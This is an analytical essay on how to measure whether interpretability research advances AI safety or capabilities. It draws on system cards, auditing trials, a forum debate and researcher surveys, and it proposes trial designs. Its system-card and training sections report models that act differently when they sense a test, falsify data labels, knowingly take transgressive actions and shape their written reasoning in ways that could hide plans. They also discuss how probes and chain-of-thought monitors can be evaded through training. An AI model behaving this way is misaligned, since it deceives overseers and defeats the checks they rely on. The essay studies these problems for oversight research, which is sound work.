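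This comparison provides part of the counterfactual share, but only for the tools in the trial. Experiments also test tools, while $N$ is the net effect of a finding. For example, sparse autoencoders grew partly out of the superposition hypothesis, and no audit can measure how much of their performance is due to that hypothesis.

Success rates also give every flaw the same weight. If one of the 14 AuditBench behaviours would cause a catastrophe and the other 13 were nuisances, a tool that always found the catastrophic one but none of the others would score 7%, far below chat alone, but would be the most valuable tool in the trial. One of the planted behaviours is becoming steadily more peppy as a conversation goes on, so an average over them may reveal little about how well a tool finds the rare flaws that carry most of the risk.

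None of these audits measured $k$, the size of the capability gain, or gave its researchers a reason to look for it. Engineers could use the same tools to find out why a model fails at ordinary tasks, and a trial that also gave them the tools for that purpose could measure the gains to both safety and capabilities.

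## What AI companies say about their own use

The companies that build the most capable models could run such a trial themselves, and some may already have done something close to it. Before engineers change a training recipe, they normally train one small model with the change and one without it to measure the gain directly. Their company also knows which interpretability tools its safety team used before a release, what those tools found, and whether anyone retrained the model or delayed the release as a result. It knows part of the counterfactual share, since it knows which other fixes its staff had tried, but it doesn't know how close its competitors were to the same idea.

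AI companies publish very little about how they use interpretability research themselves. Most of what they do disclose is in system cards, the documents they release with a new model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards.

### System cards

Anthropic probably discloses the most. Its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes an investigation of cases in which the model had deceived by omission, for example by leaving out concerning information about Anthropic. As part of the investigation, Anthropic monitored which internal features were active. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, three months later, Anthropic wrote that it had "experimented with interpretability methods" as practical tools. It listed activation oracles, sparse autoencoder features, and attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another as the model produces an answer.

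Anthropic also used Opus 4.6's internals to study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test will look safer than it is. Anthropic turned down the internal representations of being tested and repeated its behavioural audits. Some kinds of misbehaviour rose modestly, especially cooperation with harmful instructions and with misuse, while the other evaluations changed little, according to the result quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

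Anthropic offered two interpretations of this. The model may be more likely to help with misuse in real life than the tests suggest, or its suspicion may be part of how it recognises misuse attempts, in which case it would be just as suspicious of real ones. The blogger said the second interpretation shouldn't be hard to test, and noted that the intervention mostly reduced the model's stated awareness and had little effect on its unstated awareness.

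OpenAI faced the same problem with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and addressed it with a method that needs no access to the model's internals. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI replayed 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, and had the new model redo the last step of each. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison on tasks where neither model had mentioned being tested, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

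OpenAI's filter catches only the suspicions a model writes down. Anthropic's method could in principle detect unwritten ones, although the blogger's remark suggests it does so poorly. The two companies used different models and different tests, so their cards don't show how much looking inside a model adds to reading what it writes.

Anthropic's later cards rely more on model internals. According to *Section 4b*, hugobowne's summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic picked out sparse autoencoder features for concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (earning a high training score without doing the intended task). An automated pipeline then regularly sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and used those features to monitor them. In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions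 to reach a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive.

If that is right, it matters because knowingly breaking a rule needs a different remedy from misunderstanding it. But the claim depends on how a feature is interpreted. Karvonen and colleagues found that current tools usually detect the relevant features but seldom link them to the behaviour, so a feature for wrongdoing could be active without influencing what the model does.

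According to the monitoring section of the Astra card, OpenAI's monitors read the text of a model's inputs, actions and chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI also reports that this text is becoming less trustworthy. In one test, it told models how to write their reasoning, for example in alternating capital and small letters. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. A model with that much control over its reasoning might be able to keep a plan out of it. OpenAI therefore lists activation monitoring, which would read the model's internal state, among the alternatives it is investigating.

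OpenAI's shorter *Safety overview* (2026) discloses no uses of interpretability. It calls for auditing techniques beyond the chain of thought but doesn't name any. The full system card has at least one ambiguous sentence, which *GPT 6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* quotes: "We use probes to identify refusals." OpenAI was estimating the upper limit of Astra's dangerous abilities, and it counted a refusal as a success because a model that declines a task might have been able to do it. In interpretability, a probe reads a model's internal state. If OpenAI meant that kind of probe, it used an interpretability tool to judge how dangerous its flagship model is. But other engineers use the word for a test prompt or an ordinary text classifier, and the quoted sentence doesn't show which meaning applies.

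Google DeepMind has made the clearest claim of routine use. Its researchers wrote in January 2026 that their work had informed the deployment of probes against misuse in public versions of Gemini, Google's main model. A probe takes little extra compute because it reads an internal state that the model already computes.

*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a forum post by someone who mentions having a team at Google DeepMind, gives the least flattering view of the other uses. It calls the uses of interpretability in Anthropic's system cards "experimental and non-load-bearing", and its writer adds in the comments that nobody has really shown internals to do anything important yet, apart from misuse probes. The post seems to date from early 2026, so it probably predates the two Mythos cards.

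### Whether an outsider could check

Outsiders can check some claims about behaviour. OpenAI gave Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, three days with a near-final version of Astra, with access to its chain of thought for two of them. In one simulated task, Apollo found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo warned that such low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Apollo had little time and Astra often wrote that it was being evaluated.

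Claims about internals are harder to check, since the companies keep their best models' weights private.

| Company and model | Claim | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | Turning down the sense of being tested modestly raised some misbehaviour | The weights and the audit prompts |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | The model is aware that some of its actions are transgressive | The weights, the transcripts, and proof that the feature means awareness |
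| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | The company is investigating activation monitoring | Nothing to check yet |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini | Misuse probes run in deployed versions | A log of which safeguard stopped which request |

Someone could count how often Gemini refuses harmful requests, but a refusal looks the same whether it came from a probe, a text filter or the model's own training. None of these claims includes the number an evaluator would most want, which is how many problems the company would have missed without the tool.

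*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, written by an outside reader, praises Anthropic's thoroughness but questions how confidently the card states its conclusions. Many of the AI evaluators come from the same model family as the model they judge, so their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions. The same objection applies to interpretability when an AI model from that family labels the features.

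How much a company discloses also depends on its habits. thezvi's *GPT 5.5* calls OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" compared with the ones Anthropic had just published. A list of disclosed uses would therefore show Anthropic far ahead of OpenAI even if their engineers used interpretability equally often.

### Goodfire's plan for training

System cards are about safety, so they seldom describe uses of interpretability to improve a model. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, has been more open about such uses. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, published in February 2026, describes a plan to use the tools during training. Developers currently train a model, test it, adjust the data or the reward, and train again. Goodfire wants to look at what the model is about to learn from each example and decide whether to let the model learn it.

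Its illustration is a text in which the model does basic arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts would make the model better at arithmetic and also make it talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire scores every sparse autoencoder feature $f$ by how much the text would affect it:

$$A_f = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_{f,t}\,(d_f \cdot g_t).$$

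Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the text and $z_{f,t}$ is how active the feature is at token $t$. The vector $d_f$ is the feature's direction in the model's internal state, and $g_t$ is the gradient, which shows how training would push that state at token $t$. The score is large when the feature is active and the push lines up with its direction. In the example, arithmetic features score highly, but so do pirate features and some that people would be unlikely to look for, such as one for transitional phrases beginning with "So".

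A developer could then keep the arithmetic and discard the pirate talk. Goodfire says deleting the pirate direction from the gradient doesn't work, because the model learns another way to represent the same thing. The company says other algorithms allow this kind of selection, but its essay doesn't describe them. Goodfire hopes that a language model with a written set of principles could eventually make these choices for every training example.

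In its first, simpler demonstration, Goodfire took a probe that detects hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, and used its output as a reward for reinforcement learning. The model in training writes an answer, a frozen copy of the model processes it, and the probe reads the copy's internal state. Training therefore can't improve the score by changing the internals that the probe reads, though it can still change the wording. Goodfire reports that the method held up over billions of tokens of training and that, to the company's surprise, the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model itself. When Goodfire published the essay, it had announced the paper with these results but had not yet released it.

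### Safety gain or capability gain

Goodfire's reduction in hallucinations could count as either a safety gain or a capability gain. A model that hallucinates less is less likely to mislead a doctor or a lawyer, and it is also a better product that can do more paid work. Goodfire expects the same approach to improve alignment and to make learning more efficient through detailed feedback in ordinary language.

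For a single technique with both effects, the counterfactual share is the same for each, because the two gains arrive together or not at all. The formula for the net effect becomes

$$N = q\,(s - wk).$$

Suppose the safety gain from fewer hallucinations is 2 and the capability gain is 5 (both numbers are invented). $N$ is $-3q$ with an exchange rate of 1 and $+q$ with an exchange rate of 0.2. Unusually, better evidence about what would have happened anyway can't change the sign in this case. With an exchange rate of 1, a report that listed only the safety gain would give $+2q$ and one that listed only the capability gain would give $-5q$, though each would be accurate about the gain it listed.

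Even $s$ is uncertain, because people may check a model less carefully once it is usually right. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is a precedent. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, and it also made chatbots much more useful.

### Training on internals

Many people in AI safety object to Goodfire's plan because they want to keep interpretability as a test set, meaning a check that developers never train against. This objection has little to do with capabilities. Suppose a developer trains a model until a probe no longer detects deception. The model may have stopped deceiving, or it may now deceive in a form that the probe can't detect. The developer can't tell which, because they trained against the one tool that might have shown the difference. Some call training against such a check "the most forbidden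 technique". In the formula, it is a safety use with a negative $s$.

*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends this research on the grounds that all training optimises a proxy for what developers want. Developers already train on behaviour even though they also test it, and the author sees no fundamental reason to treat internals differently. Internals might also capture things that behaviour can't, such as whether a model did the right thing only because it knew it was being watched. The author doesn't claim that frontier developers should use these methods, only that someone should research their effects.

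The author also argues that evasion isn't inevitable, since training takes the easiest route to a high score. If a model can do well on a task only by defeating the probe, the probe has to be very robust. But if the model could do well either honestly or deceptively, the probe only has to make deception less convenient than honesty. On this argument, a probe should be safer for steering a model between two ways of solving a task than for suppressing something the task rewards.

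Even the author thinks some methods are worse than others. Retraining the probe every hundred steps would push the model towards internals that no probe can read. If the probe is frozen instead, a new probe may still be able to read a model that has learned to evade the first one. One commenter expected that using a probe only as a reward would also teach a model to evade probes in general. The author replied that the reward models developers have long used are practically probes on a model's last layer, and that nothing very bad seems to have resulted.

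Critics replied that the burden of proof was on the wrong side. One predicted that companies would adopt any useful technique unless someone had already shown that it hides bad behaviour. As evidence, the critic said that Anthropic at first trained against its models' chains of thought and that OpenAI had to write a paper to show that this leads to hidden reasoning. The author replied that someone else could easily run tests for hidden bad behaviour, and that if simple probes break, other tools such as activation oracles may still work.

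Goodfire proposes to divide the tools accordingly, using those that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, in training and keeping those that need more, including activation oracles and AI agents that investigate a model, for the final test. The company admits that tools that share an assumption about how models store concepts, such as superposition, could still all fail together.

The dispute also complicates the comparison between safety and capability uses. The author guesses that training on internals purely for capabilities, such as tidier code, would damage audits much less than training on them for safety, because nobody audits for untidy code. If so, a safety use might ruin the safety tools while a capability use left them working. The author thinks preventing reward hacking would count as both uses and might make deception harder to detect.

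The people in this discussion couldn't settle whether companies already train this way. The author thought it would be a "massive pain" to fit such methods into a frontier company's training software and didn't expect it to happen soon. A commenter thought the changes would take them a few days at most. Another asked whether companies already do this, but acknowledged that trade secrets might stop the author from answering.

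### What silence can tell

The public also may not know when companies use interpretability for safety. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days of releasing it because it had made the model sycophantic. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts treats the episode as a missed chance for interpretability, but he qualifies this with "As far as the public knows".

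Potts was right to add that. If OpenAI's engineers had used a probe to find which training change made the model flatter people, and it had confirmed what they already suspected, they would have had no particular reason to publish the result. Potts would have seen the same thing from outside either way. So the episode can be counted only as a case in which a company didn't report using interpretability, not as one in which it didn't use it.

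OpenAI's silence is still weak evidence that interpretability did not play a decisive part. If it had, OpenAI would probably have told people, because the company had just embarrassed itself in public and a story about finding the cause inside the model would have helped its reputation. Silence about capabilities is almost useless as evidence, because a company that made its model cheaper to run by studying its attention heads would have strong reasons to keep quiet.

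Potts concludes that interpretability has no safety success to show, though it is one of his favourite research areas and he wrote the essay for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he says he would rely on large teams trying to break the model by testing its behaviour, and invest in interpretability for when those tests start to fail.

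### Who gains from disclosure

Companies have reason to publicize safety uses of interpretability and keep capability uses secret, so the public record will underrepresent capability uses. Suppose a company's publications mention five safety uses and one capability use. If it discloses half of its safety uses but only one in 20 of its capability uses, it actually has 10 safety uses and 20 capability uses. Safety uses are more common in this example only if the company is less than five times as likely to disclose a safety use as a capability use, and nobody outside the company knows that ratio.

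Companies also keep some safety uses secret to avoid helping attackers, which may be why they announce that they have probes to detect misuse but give few details about the deployed versions.

Vendors profit from overstating how much interpretability helps both capabilities and safety. Goodfire tells customers that interpretability will make training more efficient and tells safety researchers that it will help with alignment. Both claims may be true, but Goodfire's essay is an advertisement as well as a research plan. In the comments on the post defending training on model internals, one critic asked where Goodfire's investors expect more than $1.2 billion of future profit to come from, if not from helping frontier companies train their models. The post's author thought frontier companies would be poor customers, because there are only about five of them and each could rebuild the methods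 itself, and doubted that any would pay more than about $25 million. The author thought companies that adapt open-weight models were a likelier market.

If that guess is right, a good deal of adoption could happen at firms that publish no system cards at all.

### What companies publish

AI companies also disclose what they work on by publishing research. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024, and put each into the one category that fitted best. Mechanistic interpretability had 19 papers, or 24%, second to improving human feedback with 31. No paper was about controlling AI systems that developers don't trust. According to the text, Anthropic published 12 of the 17 interpretability papers, but the table lists 19, perhaps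 because the researchers corrected an error in their code and didn't update every figure.

Delaney and colleagues counted only papers, leaving out work that companies didn't publish or shared in another form, so their count doesn't measure what companies used. They consider this exclusion a potentially significant limitation. They give several reasons why a company might keep safety research to itself. Some of it makes systems more capable as well as safer, so publishing it could help competitors or foreign governments. Companies also sometimes don't publish because nobody wants to spend weeks writing a paper.

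They expected this to affect some topics more than others. Publishing work on resisting attacks is risky because attackers can read it, while publishing mechanistic interpretability work is "relatively unproblematic". The 24% may therefore overstate interpretability's share of the safety research companies actually do.

Delaney and colleagues also asked what a company gains from each kind of research. Customers hardly notice interpretability, but it impresses the technical staff whom companies want to hire. It might help a company comply with rules that require explanations of AI decisions, though a company might also fear that better tools would bring such rules sooner. It could also make models more useful by speeding up the science behind them, for which Delaney and colleagues cite Hyena. They expect this benefit to be indirect but possibly large. Companies have a reason to publish research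 that helps them recruit, but they usually have a reason to keep research private if it improves their models. A company that came to see interpretability mainly as a way to improve its models would probably publish less of it, and outsiders could mistake the drop for a loss of interest.

AI companies have probably become more restrictive about publishing since that count. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of papers and now held back strategically important ones on generative AI for six months. The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers out of 100 on what they disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which used different indicators and included more companies in 2025. Neither source singles out interpretability. But a researcher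 who repeated the 2024 count today would find it hard to tell whether a difference came from what companies study or from what they allow their staff to publish.

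## Surveys of researchers

An anonymous survey could ask employees of AI companies about unpublished uses of interpretability that they know about, but no published survey seems to have done this. Existing surveys collect researchers' impressions of the field so far or their opinions on what people should work on next.

### Language processing without interpretability

Alongside their citation study, Mosbach and colleagues ran a survey from March to June 2024. They advertised it through their own networks, social media and mailing lists. Of the 138 people who answered, 61% did not work on interpretability and analysis.

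Respondents rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) whether the last five years of progress in NLP would have been impossible without interpretability and analysis research, and whether it would have been slower. Most agreed only that it would have been slower.

Asking about the whole field avoids the undercounting that happens when interpretability groups duplicate each other's findings. However, the wording made it hard to give any answer but "slower", because almost any useful research speeds a field up a little and few fields would stop without one of their branches. "Slower" could also mean a delay of any length.

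In this survey, respondents who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than other respondents did, as did those who read the most about it or used its concepts most often. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that these people may know the field better, or that they may be judging the average paper while outsiders mostly read the few famous ones. If a few famous papers account for most of the field's effect, the outsiders' ratings could be the better guide to the total. The survey answers don't show which explanation is right.

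The survey also found influences that citations can miss. Of the respondents outside interpretability, 60% said interpretability research gave them research ideas and 65% said it changed their picture of what models can and can't do. Only nine of the 138 said it had no influence on their work. These answers show a form of adoption, but the questionnaire had no question about whether the resulting research made models safer or more capable.

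### Reasons for valuing the field

The questionnaire also asked whether interpretability and analysis research is important, and 133 respondents said it was. The most popular reason, at 90%, was understanding models' limitations and capabilities, which could help either safety or capabilities. Half of all respondents chose "improving model capabilities". "Developing safety mechanisms" was also an option, but it is not among the four most popular reasons that Mosbach and colleagues report, so probably fewer respondents chose it than chose improving capabilities.

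Respondents who tick a reason for valuing interpretability may be expressing a hope about the field's future. For engineering large language models, 31% of respondents called interpretability unimportant and 47% called it somewhat important, which leaves about 22% for "very important". The share who called it very important was 63% for work on factuality and reasoning, and 72% for work on societal implications, bias and misuse.

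The gap between the 72% and the 22% does not show that interpretability mostly helps safety. The questionnaire's definition of interpretability and analysis research includes "analyzing model bias" as an example, so people who study bias are often already doing this kind of research, which makes the 72% partly true by definition. The 63% also complicates the comparison, because it concerns reasoning, and a model that reasons better is more capable.

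### Who answered and what they were asked

PhD students made up 41.3% of the sample, and many of them had probably been in the field for less than the five years they were judging. Another 27 respondents were industry researchers, but only one worked in industry outside research. Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge that their results are better evidence of influence on research than on applications.

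People who think interpretability is irrelevant are also less likely to spend twelve minutes on a questionnaire about its impact. Suppose that those who consider it unimportant for engineering language models were half as likely to answer as everyone else. Their true share would then be

$$\frac{2 \times 31}{2 \times 31 + 69} \approx 47\%,$$

not 31%. The same correction would barely change the finding that nearly everyone considers the field important, because so few respondents disagreed. Selection matters most for the questions on which people were divided.

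The questionnaire did not define "progress", so the average rating may mix different kinds of gains and has no clear meaning. One respondent also complained that the questions about usefulness did not compare interpretability with other work, so someone could call it useful and still think the time would be better spent on something else.

### Ranking research by promise

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025) asked researchers to compare fields, but only on how much they could reduce harm. It divided research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas. Of the 515 researchers invited, many of whom had written well-known papers in these areas, 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025.

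Respondents picked the categories that matched their expertise and rated the areas within them on two five-point scales. For importance, they rated how strongly they agreed that solving an area's core problems and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. For tractability, they rated how strongly they agreed that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable advances. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score of up to 25, dropped 29 areas with too few ratings, and ranked the other 76.

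| Interpretability area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 | 13 |
| Transparency | 4.13 | 3.63 | 14.95 | 29 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge (finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal) | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.81 | 39 |
| Explainability | 4.00 | 3.43 | 13.71 | 40 |
| Developmental interpretability (how a model's internals change during training) | 3.75 | 3.29 | 12.32 | 50 |
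| Interpretability foundations | 3.38 | 3.43 | 11.57 | 55 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 | 60 |

Feature and circuit analysis, the area closest to reverse engineering, ranked last of the seven areas. Checking whether interpretability methods work ranked first, which fits the lack of agreed tests that Barez and colleagues describe.

Each of these averages comes from six to eight people, so the ranking of the areas is very uncertain. Raters disagreed about feature and circuit analysis more than about almost any other area. Only two sets of seven ratings fit the published average and variance for its importance. Four people agree that it is important and three disagree in one set, five agree and two disagree in the other, and neither set includes a neutral rating. The average of 3.43 therefore reflects a split among the raters rather than shared mild approval. The gap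 in importance between this area and the top-ranked one is 0.95 points, with a standard error of about 0.7 if the ratings are independent, so it could easily be due to chance.

The result also depends on how the survey divides research into areas. O'Brien and colleagues put the mechanistic study of in-context learning in a separate category from interpretability, with Olsson's paper on induction heads as one of its examples. That category received too few ratings to be ranked, so the survey has no score for the line of research behind the best-known capability gain.

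### Why promise doesn't measure past effects

A promise score is a forecast. When raters answer the importance question, they assume that researchers have solved an area's problems and that developers use the solutions. An area that has achieved nothing in ten years could still rank first if raters think that success would matter and that $10 million would bring it closer. An area that had already prevented a disaster might rank low because little remained to be done.

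The tractability question is counterfactual, since it concerns what an extra $10 million would add in the next two years. But its answers can't determine the counterfactual share $q$, which concerns findings already made.

Neither question mentions capability gains, though a careful rater could subtract them when judging how much an area reduces risk. The top-ranked area was the study of how new abilities emerge as models grow, including scaling laws for particular tasks. Bereska and Gavves include earlier scaling laws in their list of capability advances. One respondent worried that advances in dual-use capabilities, which can serve both harmful and useful purposes, could offset the area's safety benefits. This worry could affect the ranking only if the respondent lowered a score because of it.

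The ranking is more useful for judging whether interpretability is a good use of money compared with other safety research. But the raters chose their own categories, and 52 of the 53 found at least one area both important and tractable. The survey was anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check whether people favoured their own research.

### Asking about capability side effects

An earlier survey, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024), asked the question closest to whether interpretability research advances AI capabilities. It surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, almost all recruited through a post on LessWrong. They included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and 18% said they were leading or helping to lead an alignment organisation.

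Respondents generally disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that has "some probability" of advancing capabilities. They also generally disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. They were most enthusiastic about interpretability and about evaluations, which test what models can do.

Berg and colleagues interpret the disagreement as a belief that capability research is moving so fast that alignment research probably adds little to it, which means a low $q$ for capability gains in the formula. But respondents could have disagreed for other reasons. Some might expect large side effects but think the safety gains are worth more, which is a view about the exchange rate. Others might have thought "some probability" was so broad that the rule would forbid nearly all research. The question was about what researchers should do,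 so people with opposite beliefs about the effects of their work could give the same answer.

Berg and colleagues also asked respondents to predict the rest of the community's answers. Respondents wrongly expected their colleagues to see capabilities and alignment as incompatible, which is a reason to prefer even a flawed survey to one person's account of what the field thinks.

There appears to be no survey from 2025 or 2026 that asks alignment researchers about the capability side effects of their work.

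NLP and alignment researchers also have reasons to misjudge capability gains in opposite directions. In the NLP questionnaire, improving capabilities counts as a merit of interpretability, so researchers who want the field to look useful have a reason to select it. Many alignment researchers see capability gains as a drawback, which gives them a reason to think their own work contributes little to them.

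| Unknown | Mosbach and colleagues (NLP) | O'Brien and colleagues (AI reliability and security) | Berg and colleagues (alignment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | How often do you use interpretability concepts, and how do they influence your work? | No question | No question |
| Size of gain | How important is the field to five areas of NLP? | Would solving this area significantly reduce severe harm? | No question |
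| Counterfactual share | Would progress have been slower, or impossible? | No question about the past | No question |
| Exchange rate | No question | No question | Should people avoid alignment research that might advance capabilities? |
| Rare large cases | Which papers, up to five, have influenced you? | No question | No question |

None of these surveys asks the same people how much interpretability has helped safety, how much it has helped capabilities, and how much of that progress would have happened without it. Combining their results doesn't answer these questions, because what a PhD student counts as progress in NLP differs from what an alignment researcher counts as a capability advance.

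### Why more respondents barely help

A larger survey would help less than one might expect, because researchers learn about the effects of interpretability from the same few cases, such as H3 and induction heads. Their estimates of how much interpretability helps capabilities will therefore probably be wrong in the same direction.

Suppose each respondent's answer equals the right answer plus an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two respondents have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average of $n$ answers is

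$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1 + (n-1)\rho\big).$$

If the errors were independent, it would be $\sigma^2/n$. So $n$ correlated answers are worth only as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With the 138 answers from the NLP survey and a correlation of 0.3,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{138}{1 + 137 \times 0.3} = \frac{138}{42.1} \approx 3.3.$$

The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption. The table shows how the result changes with other values and with a survey ten times as large.

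| Correlation between errors | Worth of 138 answers | Worth of 1,380 answers | Upper limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 138 | 1,380 | None |
| 0.01 | 58 | 93 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9.4 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.28 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

If respondents' answers have a correlation of 0.3, increasing a survey from 138 respondents to 1,380 adds the equivalent of one twentieth of an independent answer. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, at most eight respondents rated any interpretability area. Eight respondents would be worth 2.6 independent answers, not far short of the 3.3 from 138 respondents.

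The usual margin of error assumes that respondents' errors are independent, so it is too small when their errors are positively correlated. If individual errors have a standard deviation of one point on the five-point scale, the average of 138 independent answers has a standard error of 0.09. If the correlation between respondents' errors is 0.3, the standard error is 0.55, and the average could be a whole point off. The correlation can't be estimated from the answers alone, because an error that everyone shares shifts all the answers in the same direction and looks like agreement.

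A survey provides much more independent evidence if its respondents know different cases. Suppose the 138 respondents were two groups of 69, with a correlation of 0.3 between answers within each group and none between the groups. Each group would be equivalent to about 3.2 independent answers, and the survey to about 6.4, nearly twice as many as if all 138 answers had a correlation of 0.3 with one another. Engineers at AI companies could be the second group, since they have seen uses that never became public, though their employers may forbid them to describe those uses.

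## Which measurements would reduce the uncertainty most

A measurement is worth making only if its result could change someone's decision, such as whether to publish an interpretability finding. The value of information is how much the measurement improves the outcome of that decision, on average.

Suppose publishing a finding openly is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, and withholding it is worth 0. Publishing has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.20, so a researcher with no further evidence should publish. Now suppose a study can test whether publishing would do good or harm, and its result is correct 80% of the time in either case. The table shows what the researcher should do after each possible result, for this study and for one that is correct 60% of the time.

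| Study | Report | Chance of this report | Expected value of publishing after it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time | Good | 0.56 | +0.71 | Publish |
| Right 80% of the time | Harm | 0.44 | −0.45 | Hold back |
| Right 60% of the time | Good | 0.52 | +0.38 | Publish |
| Right 60% of the time | Harm | 0.48 | 0 | No difference |

With the better study, the researcher publishes after a good report and otherwise holds back. This strategy is worth 0.56 × 0.71 + 0.44 × 0 = 0.40, which is 0.20 more than publishing without a study. The weaker study adds nothing, because even a report of harm only brings the odds to even, so holding back is no better than publishing.

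In general, if the researcher starts out thinking that publication does good with probability $p$, and the study is right with probability $a$, the value of the study in this example is

$$V = \max\big(0,\; a - \max(p,\, 1-p)\big).$$

The inner maximum is how often the researcher would expect to be right by acting on their existing opinion. A study helps only if acting on its result would be right more often than that. The 80% study raises the expected chance of being right by 0.30 for someone who is evenly divided, but adds nothing for someone who is already 90% sure in either direction. So the people who argue most confidently about interpretability have the least reason, by their own estimates, to wait for evidence.

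The five designs below differ in which unknowns they measure in the formula for the net effect, and in whose cooperation they need.

### Giving matched teams the same finding

The existing trials of auditing tools gave an investigator a tool for a safety task and didn't try the tool on anything else. A better trial would give the same finding to teams working on safety and to teams working on capabilities. It could run like this:

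1. A company lends a finding that it has not published. Independent researchers choose a safety task, such as uncovering a hidden flaw in a model, and a capability task, such as improving the model's recall over long texts without extra compute.
2. The organisers give all the teams a qualifying test and sort them into groups of four with similar scores.
3. Within each group, chance decides which team gets the safety task with the finding, the safety task without it, the capability task with it, and the capability task without it.
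4. After two weeks with equal compute, judges who don't know which teams had the finding score the results.

The finding has to be unpublished because nobody can unlearn it. In 2025 the nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers and decided at random, for each of 246 tasks, whether they could use AI tools. This allowed each programmer's work with AI to be compared with their work without it. The same design doesn't work for a finding, because someone who learns it for one task still knows it during the next.

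To detect a gain of $d$ standard deviations at the usual 5% significance and 80% power, a trial needs about $16/d^2$ teams in each of the four conditions. That is 64 teams in all for a gain of one standard deviation, which is very large, and 256 for a gain of half a standard deviation. If each team is two people working for two weeks, at $5,000 per person per week, the smaller trial costs about $1.3 million and the larger about $5.1 million. Testing whether the safety gain differs from the capability gain takes twice as many teams per condition as measuring either gain to the same precision, because the difference includes the noise in both estimates.

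AI agents could make it much cheaper to test whether an interpretability finding helps with a task. In April 2026 Anthropic had nine copies of Claude work on a problem in supervising strong models with weaker ones. The work took about 800 hours and cost about $18,000, according to *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026). At that rate of $2,000 a copy, 256 runs would cost about half a million dollars. Agents can also start each attempt with no memory of earlier ones, so the same model could attempt a task with and without the finding, as long as the finding came out after the model's training data ended.

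*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies run a similar comparison to learn whether AI assistance speeds up safety research as much as capability research. It lists trials with human teams as one method, but warns that these take far more effort than surveys or benchmarks. A company would also be well placed to run the trial described here, because it has the unpublished findings and the engineers.

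The choice of tasks could easily decide the result. Someone who paired a finding about attention sinks with a long-text task and an unrelated safety task would conclude that the finding mostly helps capabilities. Sceptics and supporters of interpretability could each write a list of tasks, and the organisers could draw from both lists at random. A two-week trial also favours findings that can be used quickly. Fu and colleagues built H3 some months after the paper on induction heads appeared, so such a trial would probably have recorded no gain from that paper.

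The trial would measure both gains for one finding, and so begin to answer the central question of Barez and colleagues' survey, whether understanding models makes them safer. If the judges recorded how much longer a team without the finding needed to reach the same result, both gains could be measured in the same unit, time saved. But the control teams would have only two weeks to work things out for themselves, so the trial wouldn't show what the rest of the field would have discovered in two years.

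### Keeping records of what informed a decision

Outsiders can't see most adoption of interpretability methods. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. The evidence on how companies use interpretability is no better.

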